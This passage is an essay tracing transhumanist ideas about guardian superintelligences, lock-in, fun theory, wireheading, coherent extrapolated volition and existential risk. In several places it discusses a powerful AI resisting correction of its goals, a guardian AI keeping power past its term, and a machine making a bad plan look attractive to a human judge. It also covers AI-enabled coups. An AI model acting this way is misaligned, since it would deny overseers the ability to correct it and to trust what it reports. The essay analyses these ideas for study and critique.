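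The argument depends on competition staying fierce for a very long time. A civilisation with far more resources than it needed could tolerate plenty of inefficiency, as rich countries do now. But minds that copy themselves quickly would soon use up a surplus, so abundance alone would not prevent the outcome he feared. If a singleton goes wrong, however, no other civilisation is left to do better.

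### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), Goertzel revived the idea of a temporary guardian. His AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, with a worldwide surveillance system and a large force of robots. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would stop anyone from building a more powerful AI too soon. It could not rapidly improve itself, would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel offered it as an option to consider but was not sure it was a good one.

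These limits meet several of the objections to the Sysop. Den Otter would have got his time limit, and people would have some say in what the machine did. Goertzel's plan is meant to give people time to understand superintelligence, but designers would first have to solve most of the alignment problem, including how to control something more intelligent than themselves. The machine would need to know what people would oppose if they were better informed, and to obey that restriction even though it could easily ignore it. It would also have to give up power after two centuries, when almost any mistake in its goals would give it a reason to keep it.

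### Meditations on Moloch

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander brought the case for a guardian to many more readers in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, is his name for competition that forces everyone to give up what they value. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all the farms wipes out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month, so if all the farms use one, each earns $700. But an owner who removes his filter earns $999 while the others get $699. He gains $299, and the other owners lose $999 in total. Every owner has the same incentive, and if they all remove their filters, they all earn nothing.

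The owners could appoint an inspector, but then lakes with inspectors might have to compete with lakes without them. Alexander thought the same problem recurred at every level, up to competition between countries and eventually between superintelligences. He concluded that only a superintelligence with human values, placed above all competition, could end the problem for good.

The example is sound, and it challenges the belief that free choices always produce good results, but it does not show that the remedy must cover the universe. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom described fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed well for generations, often by watching one another and punishing cheats lightly at first. Such arrangements work best among people who meet often and can recover from a few broken promises. Alexander's conclusion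 is most convincing where a single cheat could destroy everyone, so the argument again depends on whether attackers will have the advantage.

### Locking in one power

Some of Drexler's successors still want to protect people without relying on a single protector. Foresight Institute's *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* describes two traps. In one, weapons become so cheap that a few people can kill everyone. In the other, the world creates a single authority to stop them, ambitious people compete to capture it, and everyone suffers if it fails. The paper proposes avoiding both with a "multipolar" system of active shields, whose parts watch one another as well as the public and can combine against any part that goes wrong. This is the best answer so far to den Otter's question, but the system would need surveillance that the authors find appalling. It would also fail if one part could win before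 the others reacted or if the same fault affected them all.

Researchers have also come to worry about a guardian that works exactly as its makers intended. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could let an institution keep the same goals for millions of years. Its AI officials would not die or drift from their instructions, and it could store many copies of its founding values and use them to correct any errors. Yudkowsky had promised den Otter that people would be safe forever once the first hours had passed. The same stability would also preserve any moral mistakes or cruelty in the founders' values.

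The founders might well be people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a head of state or a company's leaders might seize power with AI systems loyal only to them, perhaps secretly. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order, and AI could make them unnecessary. *Liberty by Design* similarly warns that new laws alone would not restrain a government with a superintelligence, and proposes that legislatures and courts use AI to oversee the government. They would need systems about as capable as the government's, which it might be reluctant to give them. Yudkowsky was confident that a machine could be trusted with a monopoly of force, but that view has held up much less well than his claim that no human can be.

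Yudkowsky has since changed his plan. A blogger recalls in *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) hearing him propose the Sysop to an audience of five at a Foresight conference in about 2001, and contrasts this with his present campaign for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. A ban would also need somebody to detect and stop violators everywhere. But several governments could share that work and monitor one another, and they could repeal the ban if they found it was a mistake.

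## Abundance, and whose wishes a friendly AI should serve

The early transhumanists wanted a friendly superintelligence to protect people, but they also expected it to make everyone rich, healthy and clever. This raised the questions of what people would do once they had everything they needed, and who should decide what the machine gave them. Those questions mattered less for an AI that only protected people from violence.

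### What the machine was for

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler based his hopes for material plenty on machines that could copy themselves. If a replicator takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy, and every copy does the same, the population doubles 36 times in ten hours, growing from one to about 68 billion. Such machines could build almost anything from cheap raw materials. Drexler described a rocket engine that would grow in a vat in less than a day, with hardly any human attention. He also saw a limit to this plenty. Nothing travels faster than light, so the space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of the time, and a population that keeps doubling will outgrow it.

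Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop this technology quickly. His 2003 list of what it might make possible included longer lives, uploading, the revival of cryonics patients, very powerful computers, advanced weapons, space travel, completely realistic virtual reality, and fine control of human moods and motives. He thought that with so much to share, people need not argue over exact shares as long as everyone got a significant one. The 10<sup>13</sup> stars of the Virgo Supercluster come to about 1,250 for each person now alive, so someone with a thousandth of an equal share would still have a star.

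Yudkowsky often gave a shorter summary in 2001, which included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He meant it for human readers, not as an instruction to an AI. Because he wrote "involuntary", he did not have to define a good life. He thought death might be wrong only because people did not want to die, so a friendly AI could prevent what people did not want and try to grant their requests. But he knew that relying on consent left hard cases. In Egan's *Diaspora*, a citizen who goes mad could suffer for tens of thousands of years, because nobody may intervene without permission and the citizen is too confused to give it. Yudkowsky asked why the citizen had not authorised help in advance.

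### What would be left to want

Some goods would stay scarce, since only one person can win a race and only a few can be famous. But most of what people now work for would come without effort, and many critics thought this would make life unbearable. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* quotes a complaint that conservatives routinely treated endless boredom as a decisive argument against longer lives and cryonics. It also cites George Orwell's observation that authors seem unable to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live.

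The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of the boredom argument in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). It discusses Elina Makropulos, a fictional woman who has been 42 for three hundred years and no longer cares about anything. Williams pointed out that people have many desires only on the assumption that they will be alive. Someone who expects to be alive tomorrow would like a good dinner, but the dinner is not a reason to live until then. Other desires, such as the wish to finish a book, do give a person a reason to go on living. Williams thought that anyone with a recognisable human character would eventually run out of desires of this second kind.

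Behrendt (2022), in *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, finds a neglected second problem in Williams's essay: people who live very long may feel alienated by changes they never wanted. A superintelligence could bring this problem to people with ordinary lifespans by changing the world as much in ten years as it previously changed in three hundred.

Control over people's moods, one item on Bostrom's list, seems to solve both problems, because a machine with that power could make people content. Pearce and Yudkowsky both thought this could go badly wrong, but they had different ideas about what to do instead.

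### Permanent stimulation of the pleasure centre

In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and found that the rats pressed a lever over and over to stimulate certain areas. Transhumanists call a person who lives by stimulating their own brain this way a wirehead.

Pearce's 1995 manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, proposes to abolish suffering in all sentient life through genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which might seem to commit him to wireheading. He argues that pain and misery evolved because they helped genes spread, not because they were good for the creatures that felt them. He thinks better surroundings can't end unhappiness because, even after great good fortune, people's moods tend to return to a level that depends partly on their genes. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports his suggestion that the belief in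 the necessity of emotional pain may one day sound quaint. The article compares that belief with the view, expressed in a New York medical journal in 1847, that pain was vital to surgery.

Pearce (1999), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, distinguishes his programme from wireheading, the use of an electrode to stimulate pleasure in the brain. He wants people to have "gradients of bliss", moods that still rise and fall with events but never fall into unhappiness. If someone's mood now varies between −10 and +10, engineers might add 20 to every point on the scale. A good conversation that used to score 5 would then score 25, and losing a job would go from −8 to 12. The difference would still be 13 points, so the person would have as much reason as before to prefer the conversation. A wirehead always scores the maximum, so no event is better than any other and there is no reason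 to do anything. The EA Forum's *David Pearce* adds that Pearce considers his programme compatible with many values, since people could go on caring about whatever they care about now.

Pearce's proposal works only if differences in mood are enough to motivate people. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they know that fire burns. Pearce would have to give people some other warning that they could not ignore, and that warning might have to be unpleasant.

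*Wireheading Done Right* argues that wireheading deserves a fairer hearing, and that people may reject hedonism partly because it makes them look sophisticated. That may be true of some people, but there is also a serious argument against wireheading. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and thought most people would refuse to spend their lives in it. His explanation, quoted by the Rotman Institute of Philosophy, is that people want the experience of doing something only because they first want to do it. The argument isn't decisive, since people may also refuse the machine out of mere attachment to a familiar life, but it suggests that most people care about more than how their lives feel.

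Yudkowsky agreed, and in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) he called switching on the pleasure centre directly the least enlightened course of all. Pearce begins with people's moods and leaves them to choose their activities, whereas Yudkowsky began by asking which activities could stay worthwhile forever. Their views on pain were closer. In *31 Laws of Fun*, a summary he posted in January 2009, Yudkowsky considered both a world without any pain and one in which a hot stove still blisters a hand but nothing hurts unbearably. He did not say which was better, though he said nobody could write a good story about the painless one.

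### A thousand years of table legs

In Egan's novel *Permutation City*, Peer is an uploaded man whose software gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has written more than three hundred comic operas and spent 67 years studying the brain. He has now carved 162,329 table legs, and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Yudkowsky called this passage utterly horrifying in *Complex Novelty* (2008). Peer is busy, skilled and happy, so his mood gives no sign of a problem, but Yudkowsky objected that the last table leg taught Peer nothing he had not learned from the others.

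Yudkowsky's alternative was to solve new and complicated problems, of the kind that break down into smaller problems. A person who has never seen a Rubik's Cube learns several deep ideas by solving one, but learns much less from the next. Learning therefore uses up fun, and clever minds use it up faster, so a very clever immortal might seem certain to end up carving table legs. He gave this reply:

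1. A problem is fun for a mind when it is neither trivial nor impossible.
2. As the mind learns and grows, some problems become too easy, but others that were impossible come within reach.
3. Humans have more ways to have fun than chimpanzees do, so the supply seems to grow with intelligence.
4. So a mind that keeps growing need never run out.

The third step rests on a comparison of two species, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no mathematical proof. He thought the supply of fun problems could grow quite slowly and still be enough. If *N* is the size of a mind, the number of problems it can represent grows roughly as 2<sup>*N*</sup>. Even if the number of fun problems grew only as *N*<sup>2</sup>, he expected people to move on to the next level long before they had exhausted the current one. They would therefore keep changing, and after a million years a person might have little in common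 with the one who wanted to live forever, which is close to Williams's worry.

Several readers of *Complex Novelty* defended carving table legs. One said that four legs make a table and that people may enjoy making things without learning from each one. Another thought Yudkowsky had misread the novel, because Peer had not run out of better things to do and his software had picked carving at random. If so, the trouble with Peer's life is less the carving itself than his never having chosen to care about it. A third reader imagined people copying insights directly from one brain to another. Learning anything the slow way would then be a pretence, and solving a puzzle invented to pass the time would be no better than carving another leg.

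This last objection is the most serious, and it applies to kindness as well as puzzles. In 2002 Yudkowsky had worried that nobody in a safe world would ever need rescuing. He suggested that people might help their loved ones win kingdoms in elaborate games, but this would feel like real help only if losing made the loved one unhappy. He wondered whether a good future would therefore need some "managed unhappiness", and hoped that someone would find a better solution.

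In *31 Laws of Fun*, Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that a friendly AI should often hold back. He wanted people to do things with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understood, and not to have to compete with vastly superior minds. He preferred a few stable rules that were the same for everyone to a machine that arranged each life for the best. He also warned that more options can make people worse off. For example, someone who can always enter a perfect and addictive virtual world must go a thousand years without a single lapse of willpower.

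### Why a nearly right goal might be worthless

Peer has many human qualities but never gets bored with repetition. In *Value is Fragile*, posted on 29 January 2009, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that has almost all human values but also lacks boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another lacks only the idea that feelings should be about something real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He concluded that a future not shaped by detailed human values would contain almost nothing of worth.

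Bostrom had given a similar warning in 2003 about a "false utopia", a future that people might now think desirable but in which they would have permanently lost something essential.

A superintelligence can destroy something people value simply because its goals leave that value out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky pictured human values as a sum of hundreds of terms, of which an AI's programmers copy only ten. The AI then has a reason to use every available atom for those ten, because it gives the others no weight. If there are 245 equally important terms and they simply add up, the result is worth about 4% of what was possible. If some terms multiply instead, leaving one out may make the whole result worthless, just as a concert hall with superb acoustics is worthless without air.

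Whether the future would be worthless depends on which values are multiplied together. Nearly everyone would agree that a universe without consciousness has little or no value. The need for boredom is more doubtful, because someone who values only happiness could say that a perfect hour is just as good the billionth time. *In Praise of Boredom*, another January 2009 post, makes the more cautious claim that a future without sympathy, boredom or consciousness would lose most of its expected value. If happiness was among the ten terms, even 4% of a supercluster might contain a great many happy people.

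The argument also assumes that nobody can correct the machine afterwards. If people can notice a missing value and add it, an incomplete list does limited harm. Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently powerful AI would resist such changes, so he wanted its goal to include correcting mistakes in that goal.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2003 Bostrom suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to estimate how they would judge possible outcomes if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. The following year Yudkowsky turned a similar idea into a goal for the machine, proposing that the first friendly superintelligence should carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

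Yudkowsky used "volition" for what a person wants in a deeper sense than what the person chooses. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B. The definition of CEV extends this to everyone, and to much harder questions. It describes what people would wish under these conditions:

| Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | Correct people's mistakes about facts, such as which box holds the diamond. |
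| "thought faster" | Find what they would prefer after more and better thinking. |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Reduce the influence of motives they would rather not have. |
| "had grown up farther together" | Let them mature by talking to and influencing one another, not alone in a padded cell. |
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Act where their future wishes are predictable, and otherwise leave the choice open. |
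| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | Act on wishes that support one another, not on ones that cancel out. |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Let people decide which of their own desires should count. |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Let the whole procedure rewrite or replace itself if that is what people would want. |

To extrapolate, the AI would model each person's mind in as much detail as it needed and estimate how that person's wishes would change. Yudkowsky named three things that should make it cautious. "Spread" means the result is unpredictable. "Muddle" means the person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. "Distance" means how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

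Coherence requires strong agreement among many people whose extrapolated wishes are clear and predictable, without strong opposition. The strength of people's wishes matters as well as their number, so a majority can lose. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but as an illustration, if 60 people want something with a strength of 1 each and 10 people oppose it with a strength of 8 each, the opponents win by 80 to 60. He wanted the AI to need much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying all of it.

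Two days after writing these rules, he decided they were a guess about what would make a pleasant world and did not necessarily belong in the AI's starting instructions. He now thought CEV's main purpose was to find out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a constitution, another kind of AI or no AI at all.

### Fred and Steve

In Yudkowsky's best example, Fred wants to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that this is an excuse and that Fred simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will grow stronger as Fred gets older. When it models Fred with less hatred, the modeled Fred no longer wants Steve dead and is horrified that he ever did. Fred's extrapolated wish is therefore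 that nobody should kill Steve.

The result depends on what kind of person Fred would like to be. If he were proud of his hatred and wished he had fewer scruples, the same method might make his extrapolated wish more murderous. Steve would then have to rely on his own and other people's wishes to outweigh Fred's.

Yudkowsky expected this to happen often, because he thought kind wishes add up while hatreds cancel out. Suppose there are two hostile groups of 50 people each. Each person wants their own group to do well, with a strength of +1, and the other group to do badly, with a strength of −1. The total for each group is 50 − 50 = 0, so the AI has no reason to help either. If the hatred fades to indifference when people know more and become who they want to be, each total rises to 50, and the AI can help both.

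Yudkowsky did not want humans to treat one another this way. If Fred has heard the arguments and still disagrees, he thought, no one should believe a politician who claims to serve Fred's true wishes, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives. He made an exception for a superintelligence, which he expected to predict far better and, like the Sysop, to have no love of power.

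### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to begin with everyone alive. He defended this by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda if its members were about to build a superintelligence and were honestly afraid of making a mistake:

1. They think their values are right, and so does he, but at least one side is wrong.
2. If he tells them to program in the values they are sure of, they will program in theirs.
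3. He would therefore tell them to consult the wiser wishes of all humanity, and they would want him to do the same.
4. Each side should follow the advice it would give the other.

This is a good argument against letting programmers impose their own morality, and it gives rival groups less reason to fight over who builds the machine. But it appeals only to people who admit they might be wrong. Someone who is completely certain would advise everyone to adopt the religion or philosophy they believe is correct and see no reason to compromise.

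CEV also does not settle who belongs to "humanity". Yudkowsky left it to the extrapolated majority to decide whether to include chimpanzees later. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that all humans and probably many other sentient creatures should get a significant share of the benefits, and Pearce's programme covers every animal that can suffer. Under CEV, a pig's interests would count only as much as people would care about them if those people were wiser. People might then care a great deal, but the procedure does not guarantee it.

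A six-month-old does not wish to become an adult, so an AI that followed each individual's wishes might make babies very powerful without their growing up. This was one reason Yudkowsky preferred to start with a collective wish. He also thought that a collective system could later vote to let everyone go their own way, while a purely individual one could not change its basic rules.

Carrying out a collective wish can be cruel to minorities. Yudkowsky imagined that 80% of people might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. They might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, because the rule would not harm any of the voters. He admitted that this was a real possibility. Christian Rovner, a correspondent, was troubled that CEV did not rule it out and thought that some rights should not depend on what a majority wanted. Yudkowsky answered that an AI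 could learn about such rights only from people, and that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong.

That isn't a strong reason to write down none. A list could be very short, and a ban on torturing conscious beings is much less likely to be a mistake than a complete moral code. Yudkowsky feared that once programmers began to adjust the outcome, they would have no good place to stop. But he had already influenced the outcome by choosing whose wishes to extrapolate and how.

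The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003) criticised Yudkowsky's earlier work in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, saying that the Singularity Institute had failed to recognise the importance of the political process in making AI safe. The same objection applies to CEV, which consults a model of each person instead of letting them vote. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to replace this once people had become wise enough for their votes to match their volitions, but the machine would have to judge when they had.

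### Whether wishes would converge

People disagree partly because they believe different things or have not thought enough. Extrapolation would remove some of these disagreements but might also create new ones. Fred could grow up differently depending on which books he read first and whom he met, and Yudkowsky accepted that different future Freds would probably design different AIs. Different reasonable definitions of "volition" might also lead to different final answers, each acceptable by its own standards. He was content with this so long as people ended up somewhere pleasant to live. But programmers who sincerely tried to hand the decision to humanity might therefore still make much of it themselves.

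He replied that if there was no agreement, the AI should not force any. "Humanity doesn't want anything" would be a legitimate answer, and the project would then have to fail safely. He would let the programmers try a few other definitions, but suggested a limit of three attempts, the traditional number of wishes. This would give them log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

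CEV is more plausible the fewer questions it has to settle. Most people would probably agree, after any amount of reflection, that nobody should die in a famine or a war against their will, but they might never agree on whether Pearce's bliss is better than Yudkowsky's puzzles. Yudkowsky thought people would probably want only "emergency first aid" from the AI and would settle the rest themselves. This would avoid most of the disagreements, though the AI would still need to know where first aid ended, since some people see ageing as an emergency and want it abolished, while others regard it as part of a good life.

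### Who checks the result

Before the AI acted, the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the future it planned and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky held that programmers could refuse to switch on a CEV or shut it down before a final decision, but must never steer it.

A good future might look terrible to people today. Yudkowsky asked how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the year 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from the present might likewise reject a future because it is better than people are ready for.

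A fallible judge can still be useful. Suppose that 90% of the plans CEV might produce are good, and that the judge approves 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Approved good plans then make up 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of all plans, and approved bad plans make up 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Only about 3% of the approved plans are bad, compared with 10% without a judge. However, the judge also rejects 30% of the good plans, and people keep dying while the programmers start again. The calculation assumes that bad plans look worse than good ones, so the check would fail if the machine could make a bad plan look attractive.

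If the AI has to simulate people in great detail to predict their wishes, the simulations might be conscious and suffer. Yudkowsky hoped that a rougher model of humanity as a whole would be enough, since pollsters can predict an election without knowing how each person will vote. But he worried that avoiding conscious simulations might bias the answers, especially on the question of what counts as conscious.

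### What Yudkowsky and Bostrom later thought of it

Yudkowsky never presented CEV as finished, and warned in the essay that he might scrap it in 2005. He also feared that people would enjoy arguing about its results so much that they would do no technical work. Members of the SL4 list who wanted to speculate about what CEV would decide had to donate to the Singularity Institute, at rates from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass until the singularity.

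An archived version of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* says that MIRI's research agenda included making CEV precise enough to program. Yudkowsky came to think that pursuing CEV was the wrong task for a first powerful AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that building an AI that pursued CEV without accepting human correction was far beyond what anyone could get right on the first try. The alternative was a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it even though it does not fully share their values. He thought this was less hopeless but still extremely hard.

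In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated CEV as the leading example of "indirect normativity", which means giving a machine a way to find out what to value instead of a list of values. He was sympathetic to CEV but also considered telling the machine to do whatever is morally right. This would avoid relying on the wishes of selfish people, but morality might require something most humans would hate, such as converting all matter, including them, into as much pleasure as possible. One compromise was to let the machine follow humanity's CEV as long as it did nothing morally impermissible. Another was to give nearly all the universe to the morally best use and keep the Milky Way for people. He did not settle on any of these proposals, and thought a reliable design mattered more than a perfect one.

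### Abundance in recent writing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom returned to the question of what would be left to want. He argues that machines would make more than jobs unnecessary. If a pill could keep people fit and a robot could bring up children better than their parents, there would be no practical need for exercise or for much of parenting. His answer gives more weight to pleasure than Yudkowsky's did. People could also enjoy beauty, do things for their own sake, set themselves artificial goals and take part in traditions. Some purposes would be natural rather than artificial, because other people's wishes can create tasks that no machine can take over. For example, a friend might want you in particular to sing at her wedding, even if a machine could sing better. This is probably the best reply to the reader who thought all effort would become a pretence. Bostrom mostly assumes that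 the problems of safety and politics have been solved, so he says little about whose wishes would shape the utopia.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more concrete in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He thinks powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, and perhaps double the human lifespan. He hopes poor countries might grow by 20% a year, which would make them ten times richer in under 13 years. He expects experiments, scarce data and human institutions to slow progress, and is wary of the grand language that transhumanists used. He argues briefly that a task can be meaningful even if an AI could do it better, but leaves open how people would earn a living in the long run. He also wants a coalition of democracies to gain the lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that join it, so existing governments would make many of the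 decisions that Yudkowsky had wanted to refer to all of humanity.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicts in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that intelligence and energy will become extremely plentiful in the 2030s. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks people will find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. He defines alignment as getting AI systems to learn and pursue what people collectively really want over the long term, which is close to CEV. He gives social media feeds as an example of failure because they are very good at keeping people scrolling against their long-term preferences, and so serve what Yudkowsky calls their decisions rather than their volitions.

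Altman does not explain how anyone would discover what people collectively want, or what an AI should do if their wishes conflict. He calls for the world to start discussing these questions soon. Once alignment is solved, he wants superintelligence to be cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. That would reduce the danger of a single ruler, but it would also give many people the power to do the kind of harm that Drexler's shields and Yudkowsky's Sysop were meant to prevent.

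## Existential risk and the path from transhumanist groups to AI safety research

People who expected superintelligence to bring endless life and plenty also had a great deal to lose if it went wrong. In 2002 Bostrom called the risk of such a loss "existential risk". The term has outlasted most of the Extropians' vocabulary, and many people who worry about AI now use it without knowing or caring about its transhumanist origins.

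### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal loss that the owner can endure, while a genocide destroys a whole people but leaves the rest of humanity. An existential risk threatens everyone and allows no recovery. Its bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom divided such outcomes into four classes:

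| Class | What happens | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Someone releases self-copying nanobots that eat the biosphere |
| Crunch | Human life continues, but humanity can never become posthuman | A world government stops technological progress for good |
| Shriek | Posthumans arrive, but achieve only a small part of what was possible and desirable | One uploaded person takes over and arranges the world to suit themselves |
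| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses what people value | Competition eliminates minds that spend time on play |

He thought it would be a mistake to put the total chance of such a disaster below 25%. In his rough ranking of the bangs, a badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. In his example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for further analysis.

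The second class depends on a transhumanist ideal. If ten billion healthy, peaceful people lived on Earth at any one time, each for a century, there would be 10<sup>17</sup> lives over a billion years, about a million times as many as all the people born so far. Bostrom's definition would count this history as an existential disaster if these people could never become posthuman.

The first class also has a transhumanist element, because it refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than human beings. If machines replaced humanity and went on to do worthwhile things, intelligent life would not have died out.

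Bostrom considered crunches much less likely than bangs and did not want them to dominate anyone's thinking, but counting them as existential disasters affected his argument about technology. He wrote that people should not blame technology for creating existential risks, because people would have no chance of avoiding an existential disaster without it. This follows largely from his definition, which already counted a failure to develop advanced technology as a disaster. Someone content with a flourishing but unenhanced humanity could accept all his facts and still reject his conclusion.

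### Whether the concept still needs posthumans

In a 2013 restatement, *Existential Risk*, Bostrom wrote of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". In the class of risks he had earlier called crunches, he replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", which means coming close to the greatest achievable productivity and control over nature. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He wanted later generations to decide how to use that potential, though he thought preserving humanity forever as it is now might waste most of it.

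These definitions no longer require people to become posthuman, but they still depend on some view of what a good enough future would be. A utilitarian would regard the billion years on Earth as a terrible loss, because the galaxies could hold far more people, while someone who thinks ordinary human life is good as it is might call the same history a triumph.

Transhumanism explains where the concept of existential risk came from and why it covers more than extinction, but people can fear extinction without accepting transhumanist ideas. Extinction is also the part of the concept that has spread furthest. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) quotes a statement by leading AI scientists and executives that mentions only "the risk of extinction from AI" and compares it with pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could sign that statement without sharing the transhumanist hope for much longer lives.

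Other critics object to what the definition leaves out. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods argue that it sets an unnecessarily high threshold and ranks worldwide suffering lower if it falls short of extinction. Bostrom's example is a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, which he called endurable because humanity could eventually recover. He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, but he also proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people should maximise the chance of avoiding existential disaster. By that rule, the ten-year empire matters only if it makes an existential disaster more likely. Bostrom did not offer Maxipok as a complete ethics, and the critics are right that it would be a very bad one.

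### Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies

Bostrom wrote his paper soon after a public quarrel about whether to develop these technologies at all. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had met Kurzweil in 1998 and read part of his next book. Kurzweil's predictions of intelligent robots alarmed Joy, as did a passage in the book about people becoming helplessly dependent on machines. Joy saw some merit in the passage and was disturbed to find that Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, had written it.

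Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Robots, engineered organisms and nanobots can copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could spread very widely.
2. Making them will require knowledge, not rare materials or large factories, so small groups and even individuals could do it.
3. Defensive shields would come too late or be about as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop, and escaping into space would leave most people behind.
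4. So people should relinquish the most dangerous technologies, and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

The second step makes the danger worse and the remedy harder, because inspectors can't count ideas as they count missiles. Joy admitted that enforcement would need inspections on an unprecedented scale and would reduce people's privacy somewhat. His favourite precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, before the treaty of 1972. The Soviet Union signed that treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The precedent therefore suggests that a country can safely give up a weapon by itself, but not that every country will obey a ban.

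The Extropians disliked the proposal before most of them had read it. On 13 March 2000, a list member distinguished the end of humanity as we know it from the end of all humanlike minds (*Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us*). The member wrote that Extropians would oppose a plague that killed everyone but accepted that humanity might become entirely nonbiological. Joy thought that people who moved into machines would probably lose their humanity, so he wanted to prevent some of what the Extropians hoped for.

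Max More gave a longer reply in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits. If only responsible people gave them up, he argued, the most powerful tools would belong to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He also thought relinquishment was wrong, because billions of people were ill or hungry and these technologies might help them. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that was already happening, one person at a time.

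The practical objection is good, but the comparison with extinction is weaker, because people who die of old age leave others to carry on. More also went further than he needed to, saying that relinquishment might not be the right choice even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he found "mere survival" inadequate. Most people would want more than survival, but humanity has to survive to have anything more.

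More (2000) sent the reply to the press in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* and announced that Kurzweil and Natasha Vita-More had joined him. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) thought the technologies were inevitable and favoured ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He was willing to relinquish particular dangerous designs, but not whole fields.

Bostrom agreed that nobody could enforce a perfect ban on a profitable technology. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, as he would again in 2003. But he was much more willing than the Extropians to use force. If someone invented a machine that could easily make deadly replicators, he wanted an international coalition to regulate it and, if all persuasion failed,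 to attack any country that refused to join.

### The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*

Near the end of his 2001 treatise, Yudkowsky marked each policy with a plus or a minus sign. He gave regulation and relinquishment a minus, and gave a plus to "selective support", which meant choosing a good technology and accelerating it. He described selective support as the Singularity Institute's strategy.

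He expected legislators to choose whichever safety rules sounded best, such as unbreakable commandments like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He thought such rules would fail, and that no court could check whether programmers had given an AI good motives. A review board might improve a project less competent than itself, but it would also impose its mistakes on more competent ones.

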